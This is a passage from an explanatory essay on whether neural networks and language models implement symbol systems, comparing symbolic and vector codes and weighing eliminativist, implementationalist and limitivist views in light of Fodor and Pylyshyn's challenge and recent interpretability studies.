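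Voltages cause everything a computer does, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves noted that a VAX, a computer of the time, is a network of simple elements passing on excitation at one level and an ordinary symbol processor at another. A critic who says that the individual numbers in a neural network cause everything it does, and that "dogs as agent" is merely a convenient description of them, could therefore say the same about the symbols in a computer.

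The interventions show that one trained model has this structure, but not that it had to acquire it, so the objection about guarantees remains. They also don't fully settle whether a network can work with compressed codes alone. GPT-OSS turned sentences into the passive, as Chalmers's network did, but it had a separate vector for every word.

### Seven differences

The table compares an idealised symbol system with the vector codes found in networks.

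| Property | Symbol system | Vector code |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of a part | Exact | Approximate |
| Blends | None | Any mixture of fillers or roles |
| Adding more parts | Leaves the others unchanged | Can blur the others |
| Related items | Unrelated symbols | Similar vectors |
| Reasoning | Depends on form alone | Can depend on content |
| Nesting | Limited by memory | Limited by dimensions and layers |
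| Learning | Changes in discrete steps | Changes by small amounts |

A symbol either is an A or it isn't. McCoy and colleagues infer that the parts of language models' representations have less exact identities, because a decoder scored 0.96 on idealised tensor products but 0.71 on GPT-OSS's real vectors.

Distributed representations can encode information that doesn't fit into discrete positions. *Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of speech sounds that occupy several positions in a sequence at once, each to a different degree. A tensor product can represent this by binding the sound to a weighted sum of role vectors. Language models can also use intermediate values, as Llama 13B did when Feng and Steinhardt mixed binding tags.

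Items in a distributed representation can interfere with one another. In Gemma 2 2B, the positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied became vague in the middle of long lists, whereas adding an item to a list in a computer program doesn't make the other positions harder to identify.

A symbol system can easily combine "lock" and "-able" into "lockable", but what it has learned about "lock" doesn't extend to "fasten", because the two symbols have nothing in common. Smolensky and colleagues describe standard networks as weaker at combining parts but better at generalizing between similar items. "Lock" and "fasten" appear in similar contexts, so training gives them similar vectors, and the network treats them alike. The drawback is that similar items are easier to confuse, as Haputhanthri and colleagues found with objects that shared a colour or shape.

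A logical rule applies regardless of what its terms mean. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models were better at classifying arguments as valid or invalid when the valid ones had believable conclusions and the invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. People show the same bias, so this difference from a symbol system is not evidence that networks are bad models of human reasoning, the subject of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

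People struggle with nested sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland took this as evidence against unlimited nesting in the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand other deeply nested sentences, such as one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, so the difficulty must come from limited memory. They added that a symbol system can get more memory without changing its program, while adding units to a network changes the network itself.

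Transformers don't fit this description well, because a longer input gets more vectors while the weights stay the same. But the number of layers is fixed, and phrases nested more deeply than those in training can still be difficult for them, as they were for Lake and Baroni's network on COGS.

Distributed representations can be learned by gradient descent, the standard training method, which improves a network through many small changes to its weights. Gradient descent can't adjust a purely discrete system, because there is no small change from the symbol A to the symbol B. The networks that McCoy and colleagues studied began without any tensor product structure and acquired it during training. But language models are trained on several orders of magnitude more text than a child hears, so people may need some built-in preference for symbolic structure to learn as much from less.

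### Three positions on symbols

**Eliminativism** holds that theories of intelligence can do without symbols. (Fodor and Pylyshyn used the word for a more radical view, that psychology can do without representations.) McClelland and colleagues wrote in 2010 that symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading". The best evidence for eliminativism is that networks without built-in symbols are now the strongest systems in language, mathematics and programming. Some also solve formal problems in unfamiliar ways, such as adding numbers by rotation.

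Success alone doesn't show that a network has no symbols inside it. Vegner and colleagues point out that a network with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would defeat Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. GPT-OSS's arithmetic may be such a case, since it is the one task on which DISCOVER failed with unseen pairings, but the evidence is weak because noise could also explain the failure.

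**Implementationalism** is Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Gary Marcus, who argued that infants learn rules with variables, also defended it. The best evidence for it comes from small networks, such as the list-reversing ones, and from the transformer of Wu and colleagues. Tensor products could replace the list-reversing networks' vectors with almost no errors, and the transformer kept variable names and values separate.

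**Limitivism**, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice. McCoy and colleagues favour this view. Their main evidence is that the decoder is more accurate on idealised vectors and that about one in ten edits to GPT-OSS failed. They suggest the deviations from exact symbols may be useful, for example by letting a network combine systematic rules with statistical knowledge in a single computation.

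The choice between the last two positions depends on how strictly one defines implementation. For Guarini, a network implements a symbolic theory only if the theory completely and precisely describes how the network changes from one state to the next. A theory that wrongly predicts one edit in ten doesn't meet this standard. But some of those errors may come from DISCOVER, whose roles McCoy and colleagues wrote by hand, rather than from GPT-OSS. An implementationalist could attribute the rest to noise, comparable to the variation in a computer's voltages.

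In 2025, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues separated two questions that these positions tend to combine: whether a system uses symbols, and whether symbols are needed to describe the problem it solves. They argued that networks can now combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly, so these abilities alone are no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind. But networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. Symbols may therefore be needed to describe the problem a network is trained to solve, even if its solution doesn't use them.

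McCoy and colleagues go further and argue that symbols are also needed to describe the solution, although they accept that this structure might not have developed without symbolic data. Li and Webb's finding about varied training fits that possibility.

Limitivists also need to specify which limit they mean. McCoy and colleagues mention unlimited training, larger networks, higher numerical precision and less noise, among others, but don't choose between them. Their evidence comes from networks that had finished training, so it doesn't show whether the deviations shrink as a network approaches any of these limits. If they don't shrink, "in the limit" would be the wrong description, even though the structure is approximate.
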